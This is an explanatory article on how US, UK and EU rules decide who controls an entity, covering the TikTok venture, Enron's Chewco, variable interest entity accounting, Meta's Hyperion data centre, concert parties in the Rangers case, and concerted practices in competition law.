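A 2024 US law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American operations or face a ban. The law treats an app as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies from such a country own at least 20 percent of the business or if it is subject to their direction or control. In January 2026 TikTok announced a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. According to Outlook Business' *TikTok finally separates US operations*, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own 30.1 percent. A group led by the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX owns the remaining 50 percent.

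On one reading, control has passed to the new owners. ByteDance's stake is below the statutory threshold, and Americans hold most of the seven board seats. According to the venture's announcement, published by Silver Lake, the venture has decision-making authority in safeguarding American content. *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026) reports that Oracle will supervise data management and the training of the recommendation algorithm on American users. President Trump also accepted the plan in September 2025 as a sale that satisfied the law.

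The other reading is that ByteDance gave up shares but kept what matters. It is still the largest single shareholder. According to Trivium China (2026), a December memo from TikTok's chief executive said ByteDance would own the algorithm's intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. TikTok's existing US companies keep the advertising and e-commerce businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the 2024 law specifically required TikTok to cut ties with ByteDance over the algorithm. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, says the arrangement looks much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

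The other American tests would be stricter about ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake, which is nearly twice the level at which the FCC presumes control. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, the licence would create a presumption of control if the fee came to as little as 2 percent of the venture's expenses. The stakes of ByteDance and its investors' affiliates add up to half, as in the CFIUS example of the five foreign investors. But that matters only if they have an arrangement to vote together, and their shared history does not prove that they do.

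The second reading is convincing for advertising and e-commerce, which never moved to the venture. The licence matters more than the stake in determining which videos Americans see. Virgin America had to be free to fly without the Virgin name. The equivalent for TikTok would be a right to change the algorithm without ByteDance's consent and to keep a working version if ByteDance ended the licence.

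## Consolidating special purpose entities after Enron

Consolidated accounts combine a parent's assets, debts and profits with those of the entities it controls, as if they were one business. They show lenders and shareholders how much the whole group owes, but they do not make the parent liable for the other entities' debts. The Federal Reserve treats consolidated accounts as a sign of control.

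Accountants decide who controls an ordinary subsidiary by looking for a majority of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls a special purpose entity, a company, partnership or trust set up for a narrow task such as owning one building or a pool of loans. Suppose a retailer wants a $100 million warehouse. A new entity borrows $97 million, raises $3 million from an outside investor, buys the warehouse and leases it to the retailer, which promises to cover most of any fall in its value. The investor has all the votes but almost nothing to decide, because the contracts fix the tenant, the rent and the sale date. The retailer owns no shares in the entity, but it uses the building and bears most of the risk.

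If the retailer can leave the entity out of its accounts, it appears to have $97 million less debt. Enron, the Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, badly wanted this result. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, the company's trading business depended on a good credit rating, which more debt would have threatened.

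### The 3 percent test and Chewco

In the 1990s an American company could leave a special purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, regarded 3 percent as a minimum that might be too low in some cases.

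Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled a partnership called JEDI, so Enron did not report JEDI's debt as its own. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy out CalPERS for $383 million and needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI off its balance sheet. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to manage the new partner, Chewco. Lawyers advised that Enron would have to disclose this, so Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow, took the role instead.

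| Chewco's funding | Amount | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays | $240 million | Enron, which guaranteed it |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | JEDI itself |
| Equity that Barclays financed | $11.4 million | Barclays, except for $6.6 million that cash collateral covered |
| Equity from Kopper | $0.1 million | An Enron employee |

The equity came to 3 percent of the total, but Enron had found no outside investor. Barclays advanced the $11.4 million to two companies that stood behind Chewco. The paperwork allowed the bank to treat the money as a loan and Enron to treat it as equity, which Powers and colleagues describe as a fairly common practice at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. The secured money was not at risk, so at most $4.9 million was, or about 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital.

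Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, concluded only in 2001 that Chewco had failed the test. JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, so Enron had to consolidate both back to 1997. This added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and removed $28 million of its $105 million profit. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm had not known about the cash collateral. A similar hidden promise undermined Enron's supposed sale of assets to the bank Merrill Lynch. According to the U.S. Senate, Enron had promised to arrange a resale within six months and guaranteed a 15 percent return, so the buyer took no risk.

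The control condition would have been much harder to apply to Chewco. Kopper managed its general partner, and accountants normally presumed that a general partner controls a partnership. But Enron and Kopper had somewhat limited his powers, and he had transferred his interest in the limited partner to William Dodson, whom colleagues later knew as his domestic partner. Even if Kopper controlled Chewco, Powers and colleagues doubted that this gave Enron control, because Kopper was not a senior officer of Enron. The percentage settled the matter because investigators could trace a payment of $6.6 million.

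The 3 percent test was nonetheless far too weak. If Enron had found a real outside investor with $11.5 million and left that investor in control, it could have kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt out of its accounts. Its later "Raptor" entities did get outside equity from a partnership that Fastow managed. They were supposed to cover losses on Enron's investments, but they would have paid mainly with Enron's own shares. Powers and colleagues concluded that transactions of this kind inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

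### Who absorbs most of the expected losses?

In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, replaced the 3 percent test with Interpretation No. 46. The new rule applied to "variable interest entities", whose equity was too small to sustain their activities without further financial support, or whose shareholders lacked the usual powers and risks of owners. Equity below 10 percent of assets was presumed too small unless shown otherwise.

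One party, the "primary beneficiary", then had to consolidate the entity. This was whoever absorbed more than half of its expected losses or, if nobody did, whoever received more than half of its expected gains. "Expected losses" had an unusual meaning. If the entity's possible results are xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and their average is μ, then

expected losses = Σ pᵢ × max(μ − xᵢ, 0).

The formula measures how far results may fall short of the average, so even an entity certain to profit can have expected losses.

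Suppose a bank sets up an entity that owns $1 billion of loans. An outside investor buys a note that absorbs the first $10 million of any shortfall, and the bank guarantees the rest.

| Result compared with the average | Probability | Expected losses | Note holder's part | Bank's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million above | 75 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million below | 24 percent | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | 0 |
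| $60 million below | 1 percent | $0.6 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | 100 percent | $3.0 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

The note holder absorbs 83 percent of the expected losses, so it has to consolidate the entity. The bank does not have to consolidate it, although it chose the loans and would lose $50 million in the worst case, five times as much as the note holder. A note of just over $6 million, less than 1 percent of the entity's assets, would have been enough to free the bank from consolidating.

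The result also depends on probabilities that nobody can observe. If the worst case had a 6 percent chance and the moderate one 19 percent, with a larger gain in the good case to balance them, expected losses would be $5.5 million. The bank would absorb $3.0 million of that and would have to consolidate. A bank that wants to keep the entity out of its accounts therefore has a reason to give the worst case a low probability.

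### Conduits before and during the 2008 crisis

Many banks sponsored entities like the one in the example. These "conduits" bought loans and other assets with money raised by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of asset-backed commercial paper fell soon after FASB first proposed the 2003 rule, and that the banks most affected by the rule accounted for most of the decline. Some banks kept their conduits but paid to restructure them to avoid consolidating them. A common method was to sell an outsider a small note that absorbed most of the expected losses.

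The fall in volume is ambiguous, because some banks may have given up conduits whose main benefit was staying off the banks' accounts. Supporters of the rule would welcome that. The restructurings are better evidence of avoidance, because banks had little other reason to pay an outsider to take a thin slice of the risk.

In *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) examined what happened when investors stopped buying the conduits' commercial paper in 2007, a severe outcome that had counted for little in the calculations. Banks had used conduits to fund about $1.3 trillion of assets, usually with guarantees to the investors. The banks bore most of the losses, and those with larger conduits had lower stock returns at the start of the crisis.

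This study shows that a bank could bear most of the risk of an entity that appeared to be separate. It is an imperfect test of the American accounting rule, because many of the banks were European and the guarantees were mainly a way to reduce the capital that regulators required. Some banks also took on losses that no contract had assigned to them, which a calculation based on contracts could not have predicted. In December 2007, for example, Citigroup moved about $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles, which were similar entities, onto its own balance sheet to prevent a forced sale.

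### Power and exposure

In 2009 FASB replaced the calculation with a two-part test. A company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it has power over whichever activities matter most to the entity's financial results, and if it could also bear losses or receive gains that are significant for the entity. The audit firm EY calls this a qualitative analysis in a guide that deepquarry and McKenna cite in *Beyond the hype*.

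In the example, the bank would now have to consolidate the entity. The bank decides which loans to buy and what to do when borrowers stop paying, and its possible loss of $50 million is significant even if the chance of it is only 1 percent. Selling a slightly larger note would no longer let the bank avoid consolidation, because the outsider who bears that exposure has no power over the entity. FASB also required companies to reassess continually whether they must consolidate an entity, and abolished an exemption that had kept many loan pools off bank balance sheets.

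The change seems to have affected lending as well as reporting. *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval and Sale Decisions* (Dou, Ryan and Xie, 2018) compared banks that had to consolidate such entities with banks that did not. The banks that had to consolidate became less willing to approve mortgages and sold more of those they made.

The international standard, IFRS 10, dates from 2011 and uses similar ideas. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity, is exposed to variable returns, and can use its power to affect those returns. IFRS 10 applies this definition to all entities, whereas American rules keep a separate voting test for ordinary companies, which generally requires a majority. Under IFRS 10, a shareholder with 48 percent of a company can therefore control it if thousands of small holders own the rest. American licensing agencies similarly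 look for control in practice.

Both systems also consider whether someone can remove the decision-maker. If one investor can remove the bank as manager at any time without giving a reason, the bank is more like that investor's agent. American rules ignore a removal right in a variable interest entity unless one party can use it alone. Under IFRS 10, a right that several investors must use together still counts, but less as their number grows. Without these limits, a bank could appear to give up power by granting a removal right to fifty scattered investors who would never organize a vote.

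A company might also try to split its interests among friendly parties, so both systems add the holdings of "de facto agents" to the company's own. The American list includes the company's employees and officers, anyone who received an interest from the company as a gift or loan, anyone who depends on it for financial support, and usually anyone who needs its permission to sell their interest. Kopper would have been on this list as an Enron employee, whatever his rank.

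A list of this kind would count the friend's shares toward the investor's 30 percent cap if she had lent him the money to buy them, but it does not include a promise to vote as she asks. IFRS 10's broader definition covers anyone she can direct to act on her behalf, so his promise could satisfy it if someone could prove he made it.

### Meta's Hyperion venture

The current test requires both power and exposure, so a company can keep a large exposure off its balance sheet if someone else has the power. Critics accuse Meta of doing so with Hyperion, an AI data centre in Louisiana. Meta moved the project into a joint venture in October 2025. According to Meta (2025), funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent, while Meta manages the construction and the property. Verdict reports that Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash and that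 Meta received $3 billion from the venture.

Meta (2026) expects the campus to cost about $27 billion to develop. Meta will rent it from 2029 under four-year leases that it can extend to a total of 20 years. If Meta leaves early and a building is then worth less than a guaranteed value, Meta may have to pay the difference. The guaranteed values start at about $28 billion in total and fall over time. In March 2026, Meta put its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, including the guarantee, the first leases, its investment and its future contributions.

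Because Meta's exposure is so large, its case for leaving the venture out of its accounts depends on who has power over it. Meta judged that remarketing, which means finding later tenants or selling the buildings, would most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta does not have the power to direct remarketing, so it concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary. The short leases give this argument some force. If Meta left in 2033, the venture would own very expensive buildings without a tenant, and their value would depend on what the owners did next.

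Critics think Meta picked the wrong activity. Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, which reposts part of a Wall Street Journal report, says the venture's success will depend on Meta's decisions and its know-how in running AI data centres, whereas Blue Owl is a financier. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in January, senators argued that the structure "conceals the company's true financial condition". Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders for the debt. Fortune (2025) attributes the bonds' A+ rating to Meta's backing, although they yielded 6.58 percent, close to the level of much riskier debt.

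The critics have the better economic argument. Remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides whether to renew. If it stays for the full 20 years, the owners will not need new tenants until 2049. If it leaves early and the owners find poor tenants, Meta may have to cover much of the loss under its guarantee. But a tenant's right to leave is not obviously a power to direct the landlord's business, so Meta's reading of the rule is defensible. Under the 2003 test, Meta would probably have had to consolidate, because it seems likely to absorb most of the expected losses through its leases and guarantee.

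Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the company's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgements. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) took this as a warning and asked how something could be off the balance sheet while Meta was so clearly "on risk". deepquarry and McKenna reply that such a label is not evidence of aggressive accounting, and take no position on whether Meta was right. The label does suggest that another auditor could have reached a different conclusion about the same contracts.

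IFR therefore doubted that other companies could rely on the deal as a template. But Meta used the same ownership split again in July 2026, when it announced a data centre venture in El Paso, Texas, and said that funds managed by BlackRock will own 80 percent. That month a lawyer asked the SEC for records about the accounting for Meta's ventures with Blue Owl, according to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*.

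Unlike Enron, Meta publishes its maximum exposure. Investors can find the $45.99 billion in the notes to its accounts, so the senators' word "conceals" is too strong. But anyone who compares only the debt on companies' balance sheets will miss it. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of similar commitments (future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees) at seven technology companies, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The companies' recorded debt should exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes payments due many years from now at full value and guarantees that may never cost anything.

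## Acting in concert under takeover and disclosure rules

Most of the tests so far don't cover the investor's friend, who votes as she asks, because he is neither her relative nor her company. Takeover law does cover such allies. In the United Kingdom, people who cooperate to gain control of a company form a "concert party". If together they reach 30 percent of the votes, one of them must offer to buy everyone else's shares. American law has a similar concept, the "group", but a group only has to disclose its holdings.

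### The mandatory bid

The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the UK Takeover Code, has long treated 30 percent of the votes as control. It said in 1973 that a holding of this size normally gives control in practice, and that smaller ones often do too. Under Rule 9 of the Code, anyone who reaches 30 percent must offer to buy the remaining shares. The count includes shares held by people acting in concert with the buyer. The offer must be in cash or include a cash alternative, and according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update*, the price must be at least the highest the buyer paid in the previous 12 months.

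Suppose a company has 10 million shares, and a buyer acquires 31 percent of them, paying £2 for most and £3 for the last few. She must offer £3 for each of the other 6.9 million shares, which could cost her £20.7 million. The rule gives all shareholders a chance to sell at a fair price when control changes. It also gives her a strong reason to stop at 29.9 percent and ask a friend to buy any further shares.

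### Agreements, understandings and presumptions

The Code's definition of acting in concert has two main parts. People must cooperate under "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)", and their aim must be to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid for it. Even a nod can satisfy the first part. The second part excludes much cooperation, such as a joint complaint about the chief executive's pay.

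The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of acting in concert* (2022) distinguishes people who actually have such an understanding from those whom the Code merely presumes to have one. The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) sets out ten presumptions, in force since February 2023. They cover:

- a company and any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controller
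- two companies, if one has 30 percent or more of the other's equity
- a company and its pension schemes
- a company and its directors, with the directors' close relatives and family trusts
- a bidder or target and its investment managers or investment advisers
- a bidder or target and certain other professional advisers
- the directors of a company that faces a bid, with each other
- a person, their close relatives and the family's trusts
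- the close relatives of a company's founder, with their own relatives and trusts
- the former co-owners of a private company who received shares in a public one in exchange, or whose company itself went public

The first two presumptions treat chains of ownership differently. For the first, control means 30 percent of the votes or a majority of the equity, and the Panel does not multiply stakes along a chain. If A has 40 percent of the votes in B, and B has 40 percent of the votes in C, all three are presumed under the Code to act together. For the second, which concerns economic interests, the Panel does multiply the stakes, so A's interest in C is only 16 percent, too little for the presumption to apply.

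All ten presumptions can be rebutted. A company can normally rebut the one about its pension scheme by showing that an independent manager has absolute discretion over buying, selling and voting the scheme's shares. If the trustees kept some power to intervene, they must not use it. A large financial group may have one division that invests in a bid and others that know nothing about it. If the investment is 10 percent or less of the bidding company, the Panel will normally exempt the other divisions once it is satisfied that they are independent. Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Panel confirms changes to acting in concert definition* reports that the Panel generally wants "compelling evidence" before it sets aside either of the first two presumptions.

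Under this Code, the investor who spread 45 percent over three helpers would be presumed to be acting in concert with two of them. Her sister would ordinarily count as a close relative, and the investor's 40 percent stake in the company that holds another block is above the 30 percent line. Those two blocks total exactly 30 percent, which is enough to require a bid, so the Panel would not have to prove anything about the friend. To avoid the bid, the investor would have to show that her sister or the company decided independently.

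### The American group

Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act treats people who act together as a single owner, but the consequences are much milder than in Britain.

| | UK concert party | US group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30 percent of the votes | More than 5 percent of a class of voting shares |
| Common purpose | To obtain or consolidate control, or frustrate a bid | To acquire, hold, vote or dispose of shares |
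| Duty | Offer to buy the remaining shares | File a public report |

The report shows other shareholders that someone may be seeking influence, and it usually raises the share price, so buyers prefer to file late. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadline from ten days to five business days.

The leading dispute about groups concerned the American railroad CSX. The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, and another fund manager, 3G, built up interests in CSX through shares and cash-settled swaps, and tried to elect directors in 2008. In such a swap, a bank pays the fund any gain on a share and the fund pays the bank for any loss, so the fund has the economic exposure without owning the share. The bank typically buys the shares to protect itself.

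The trial judge in *CSX Corp. v. Children’s Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* inferred from the funds' contacts and trading patterns that they had formed a group by February 2007, ten months before they reported one. He forbade them to break the reporting rule again but let them vote their shares, and in 2011 the Second Circuit upheld his refusal to ban the votes. According to Morgan Lewis' *Latest round of CSX v. The Children’s Investment Fund*, courts will not cancel votes if the owners correct their disclosure in time for other shareholders to act on it. A fund that hides an alliance for months may therefore still keep and vote the shares it bought cheaply.

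The appeals judges could not agree on whether swaps count as ownership, so they considered only the shares that the two funds, TCI and 3G, owned outright. They ruled that the trial judge's findings on those shares were insufficient. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Rules on Formation of Groups* explains that the judges sent the case back for him to determine whether the funds had agreed to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of CSX's shares. Evidence that two funds talk often and trade alike is not enough unless it shows what they agreed to do.

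Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting* reports that in 2023 the SEC did not adopt amendments on whether members of a group must have an express or implied agreement, and instead issued guidance on common situations. Securities Law Blog (2024) summarizes the guidance as saying that shareholders do not become a group merely by discussing a company's performance, planning how to approach its management together, or even campaigning against the re-election of one director. A group requires at least some sign of an informal arrangement or coordination toward a common purpose.

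SEC staff guidance (2017, last updated November 17, 2026) goes a little further. Investors buying new shares from a company may negotiate the terms jointly, through a lead investor and a shared lawyer, without becoming a group on that ground alone. Each must decide independently whether to invest, and the contract must not oblige them to act together regarding the shares.

### Dave King and Rangers

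The Takeover Panel's longest dispute over a concert party concerned Rangers, the Glasgow football club. The Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019) describes how, in October 2014, Dave King, a businessman living in South Africa, and a group that included the investor George Letham offered the club £16 million in return for four board seats, with King as chairman. The club's chairman warned King by email that the investors would probably count as a concert party. The board rejected the offer, and King's next plan, to buy a blocking stake of just over 25 percent from institutions, also failed.

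In December the club's shareholders voted a representative of Laxey Partners off the board. Laxey, which held about 16 percent, was now willing to sell to Letham and his associates, though not to King. On December 27 Letham emailed King that he, George Taylor and Douglas Park would buy Laxey's shares at 20 pence each. He suggested that King buy the shares of another institution, Artemis, and possibly those of a third, Miton, at the same time.

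On December 31 Letham sent a reminder that his group would hold 19.7 percent after that day's purchase, and should add only Artemis's 10 percent if they wanted to stay under 30 percent. "Otherwise", he wrote, "we will have to make a mandatory offer." That same day King told his brokers to buy the shares held by Artemis and Miton, and whatever they could get from a fourth institution.

| Buyer | Share of Rangers |
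|---|---|
| Letham, Taylor and Park | 19.48 percent |
| New Oasis Asset Limited, on King's instructions | 14.57 percent |
| Total | 34.05 percent |

In March 2015 shareholders removed the directors and elected King's nominees, and he became chairman in May.

When a Panel official telephoned on January 9, 2015, King denied discussing the purchases with Letham beforehand. He later said he had deleted his emails and could not recover them, but the Panel got them from his brokers. Its Hearings Committee thought that without the emails it might well have been impossible to prove the understanding, even though everyone involved had paid the same price within three days and some of them had tried twice the previous autumn to gain influence together. The Takeover Appeal Board was more confident about circumstantial evidence. It said direct evidence would be rare and the Panel could draw reasonable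 inferences from all the circumstances, using common sense and experience. Because the Board had the emails, it did not have to decide whether circumstantial evidence alone would have been enough.

King's main defence was that he had not bought anything. A Gibraltar company owned New Oasis, a British Virgin Islands company, as trustee of a Guernsey trust for King and his family. He argued that independent trustees controlled the shares and that he could not speak for them. He had not raised this before the Panel's first ruling, and New Oasis never asked to be heard. The Appeal Board found no evidence that New Oasis or the trustee had exercised independent judgement. King had negotiated for the shares and had them put in New Oasis's name, so he and the trust were acting in concert. Nabarro's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) concluded from this that the Code looks through corporate structures.

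King then told the Scottish courts that he could not pay for the offer, which would cost about £11 million, because he had no access to the trust's money. Scottish Legal News' *Judges publish reasons for rejecting Rangers chairman’s appeal against court order* reports that the appeal judges rejected this argument too, because he had "true control" of the funds used to buy the shares and would probably keep it. A month after their order, another family company announced an offer, funded by a dividend that King had arranged.

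An independent trust would have left some evidence of its independence, such as a trustee asking questions, refusing an instruction or attending a hearing. Here, as in OFAC's case against GVA Capital, the records showed that someone else gave the orders.

Enforcement took much longer than the takeover itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | The Panel's staff order King to make an offer |
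| December 2016 | The Hearings Committee upholds the order |
| March 2017 | The Appeal Board upholds it too |
| December 2017 | A Scottish court orders him to comply |
| February 2018 | Appeal judges confirm the court order |
| March 2018 | King's side announces an offer, without a bank's confirmation that the cash is available |
| April 2018 | The Panel starts proceedings for contempt of court |
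| January 2019 | A valid offer finally appears |
| October 2019 | The Panel publishes a four-year sanction |

The Panel had never before needed a court to enforce a ruling. King's lawyers tried to stop the contempt case by arguing that it needed the agreement of the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor. The judge, Wolffe (2018), set out this argument at length in *Petition of the Panel of Takeovers and Mergers against David King* and rejected it. While giving evidence, King promised the court that he would make a proper offer.

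By then the offer was worth little to most shareholders, because it was for 20 pence a share, the price of four years earlier, and the shares had traded well above that for most of the time since. A mandatory offer succeeds only if the bidder ends up with more than half of the votes. With acceptances, King's side reached 47.12 percent, so the offer lapsed and no shares were bought under it. The Hearings Committee found no clear evidence that shareholders had suffered significant harm and accepted that King had invested for love of the club, but his motives had no bearing on whether he had to make an offer.

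The final sanction was "cold-shouldering", which meant that no firm regulated by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, could act for King on a deal covered by the Code (FCA, *Statement on Takeover Panel cold-shouldering of David Cunningham King*). This would badly hurt a bank or a frequent bidder, but Oxford Law Faculty's *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions* (2019) argues that it means little to someone who makes a single deal with his own money. King had meanwhile chaired the club for more than four years.

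### Investors who only talk

A broad definition of acting in concert can also catch investors who only want a company to be run better. Suppose four pension funds that each hold 8 percent of a company, or 32 percent together, meet to discuss its weak results. If one of them then bought a few more shares, and a regulator later decided that the four had an understanding about control, that fund might have to bid for the whole company. A cautious fund would skip the meeting. This drawback of the rule is hard to measure because nobody can count the meetings that did not take place.

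The Takeover Panel has tried since 2009 to reassure such investors that it does not normally treat shareholders as a concert party just because they vote together. It becomes suspicious when they jointly propose new directors to control the board. A plan to replace two non-executive directors would normally be safe, but one to replace the chairman and the chief executive might not be.

In the European Union, each country sets its own threshold and applies the shared definition in its own way, so investors could be treated as acting in concert in one country but not in another for the same conduct. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) responded in November 2013 with a "white list" of forms of cooperation that do not, in themselves, make shareholders a concert party. Shareholders may discuss what to raise with a company's board and then raise it together. They may also jointly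 add items to the agenda of a general meeting and agree to vote the same way on matters such as directors' pay, dividends, share issues, auditors or environmental policy.

ESMA left the appointment of directors off the list because national regulators disagreed about it. It instead published factors for them to consider, including how many directors the shareholders propose and how the shareholders are connected. Investors therefore have no firm answer on the subject they may most need to discuss. A regulator could hardly give one, since choosing the board is also the usual way to take control of a company. The list also does not protect anyone who is actually seeking control.

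### Buying in parallel

Hedge funds can gain much of the power of a concert party without any agreement. One fund leads a campaign to change a company, while others buy shares at about the same time and vote with it. Critics call such funds a "wolf pack". Five funds with 4.9 percent each together hold 24.5 percent of the company, but in the United States none has to report its stake unless they form a group.

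*Returns to Hedge Fund Activism* (Becht, Franks and colleagues, 2017) covers 1,740 activist campaigns in 23 countries. In almost a quarter of them, more than one activist fund targeted the same company, and these campaigns earned much higher returns than those with a single fund. This shows that multi-fund campaigns are common and profitable, but not that the funds agree on anything. Each fund may notice independently that a company is badly run, or later funds may buy shares because the first has announced its stake.

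Wong's *Wolves at the Door* (2020) tried to separate these explanations by looking at trading before the lead fund went public. She concluded that the evidence fitted recruitment by the lead fund better than independent discovery. Brav, Dasgupta and Mathews (2022), in *Wolf Pack Activism*, show in a mathematical model that a pack can also form without recruitment, because fund managers compete for clients' money and joining a successful campaign helps each of them look skilled. Parallel buying alone is therefore weak evidence of an understanding. The same problem arises in competition law, where the concept of a concerted practice covers coordination without an explicit agreement.

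Under the SEC's 2023 guidance, two investors may become a group through tipping. This may happen when a fund that is about to report a large stake tells another investor, intending it to buy before the report, and that investor buys as a result. The SEC can look for a message or call followed by a purchase, which is easier to prove than a shared plan for the company. Funds that only watch each other's public moves remain outside the rule.

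The British rule does not cover most of these campaigns because activists rarely need close to 30 percent of the votes. In one American study, the median activist started with a 6.3 percent stake. In Britain, the hedge fund Elliott built up about 12 percent of the investment company Alliance Trust and proposed three directors, with support from other large investors. The company accepted two of them a day before the vote, and its chief executive stepped down six months later. Even shareholders who sign an agreement with each other do not have to make a bid if their combined votes stay below 30 percent.

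## Coordination without an explicit agreement in competition law

Competition authorities have to distinguish coordinated pricing from independent decisions, much as takeover regulators do when hedge funds buy shares in parallel. Two rivals that charge the same price may have agreed on it, hinted to each other what they would do, or simply watched each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The American Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Neither law prohibits parallel conduct in itself. Firms that coordinate unlawfully remain separate entities, as the members of a concert party do, but each is liable for what they do together.

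Two petrol stations on the same road show why parallel pricing can be lawful. If one cuts its price, the other sees the new sign and matches it within an hour, so neither wins many customers. Both may therefore keep their prices high without speaking. Drivers lose as much as they would from a secret deal, but a court could hardly order a station to ignore a sign across the road, or decide how far its price should fall. Courts therefore look for conduct the firms could have avoided, usually some form of contact.

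### How the European test developed

In the Dyestuffs cases of 1972, the European Court of Justice held that firms engage in a concerted practice if they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without an agreement. About ten dye producers had raised their prices three times between 1964 and 1967, by the same percentages and at almost the same time. The court treated these parallel increases as strong evidence of such a practice because the producers had announced them in advance and so removed uncertainty about how the others would react.

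In the Suiker Unie judgment of 1975, sugar producers argued that a concerted practice required a plan. The court disagreed and held that each firm must decide its policy independently. A firm may adapt to its rivals' actual or expected conduct, but it may not contact them, directly or indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its own intentions.

The Wood Pulp judgment of 1993 limited what authorities can infer from prices alone. The European Commission had found that about 40 producers colluded, based partly on the similar prices they announced each quarter. Experts appointed by the court found other explanations for the pattern, namely that paper makers wanted early notice of their costs and that news of prices spread quickly through common customers and the trade press. The court ruled that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if collusion is the only plausible explanation,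 and it annulled most of the Commission's findings. It also held that the public announcements did not in themselves break the law, because a producer making one could not be sure what the others would charge.

An authority has a much easier task once it can prove that firms were in contact. In June 2001, five Dutch mobile phone operators met and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The European Court of Justice's *A single meeting between companies may constitute a concerted practice* (2009) announced the ruling in this case, known as T-Mobile. A concerted practice requires contact, later conduct on the market and a causal link between them, but the court presumes the link if the firms stay in the market. According to IPPT's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the firms can try to disprove the link, but the authority does not have to show that consumer prices changed.

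Under the European test, a single meeting between competitors may therefore be enough to prove coordination, while years of matching prices without any communication may not be.

### Rivals that share a partner

Firms can also coordinate through a shared supplier, customer or platform without contacting each other. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, an American appeals court, compared such a scheme to a wheel. The common partner is the hub and the competitors are the spokes, but the wheel also needs a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors. That agreement matters because American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, but judge most agreements between a firm and its supplier by their effects on competition.

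In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among competing film distributors without evidence that they had spoken to each other. A Texas cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight distributors, asking them to make rival cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business, but all could gain if they complied together. The court held that knowing of the proposed joint plan and taking part in it was enough to establish a conspiracy.

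Later hubs gave the spokes more direct assurance. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The makers did not want to give up those sales unless their rivals did too, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the finding of a conspiracy. When Apple opened its e-book store in 2010, it told publishers which of their rivals were signing up, and its contracts gave each of them a reason to stop Amazon from selling new e-books at $9.99. An appeals court ruled against Apple in 2015 by two votes to one.

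In the Eturas case, the hub was a Lithuanian travel booking system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the January 2016 judgment. At 12:20 pm on August 27, 2009, the system's administrator sent a message to at least two of the travel agencies that used it. The message said that the system would automatically cap online discounts at 3 percent from 2 pm. Agencies could still give larger discounts by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, although some said they had never read the message.

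The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part if it did not object. The agency could rebut that presumption by reporting the cap to the authorities, publicly distancing itself, or showing that it systematically gave discounts above the cap. An objection to the administrator could also be enough, since an agency did not know who else had received the message. But because of the presumption of innocence, proof that the administrator sent the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it.

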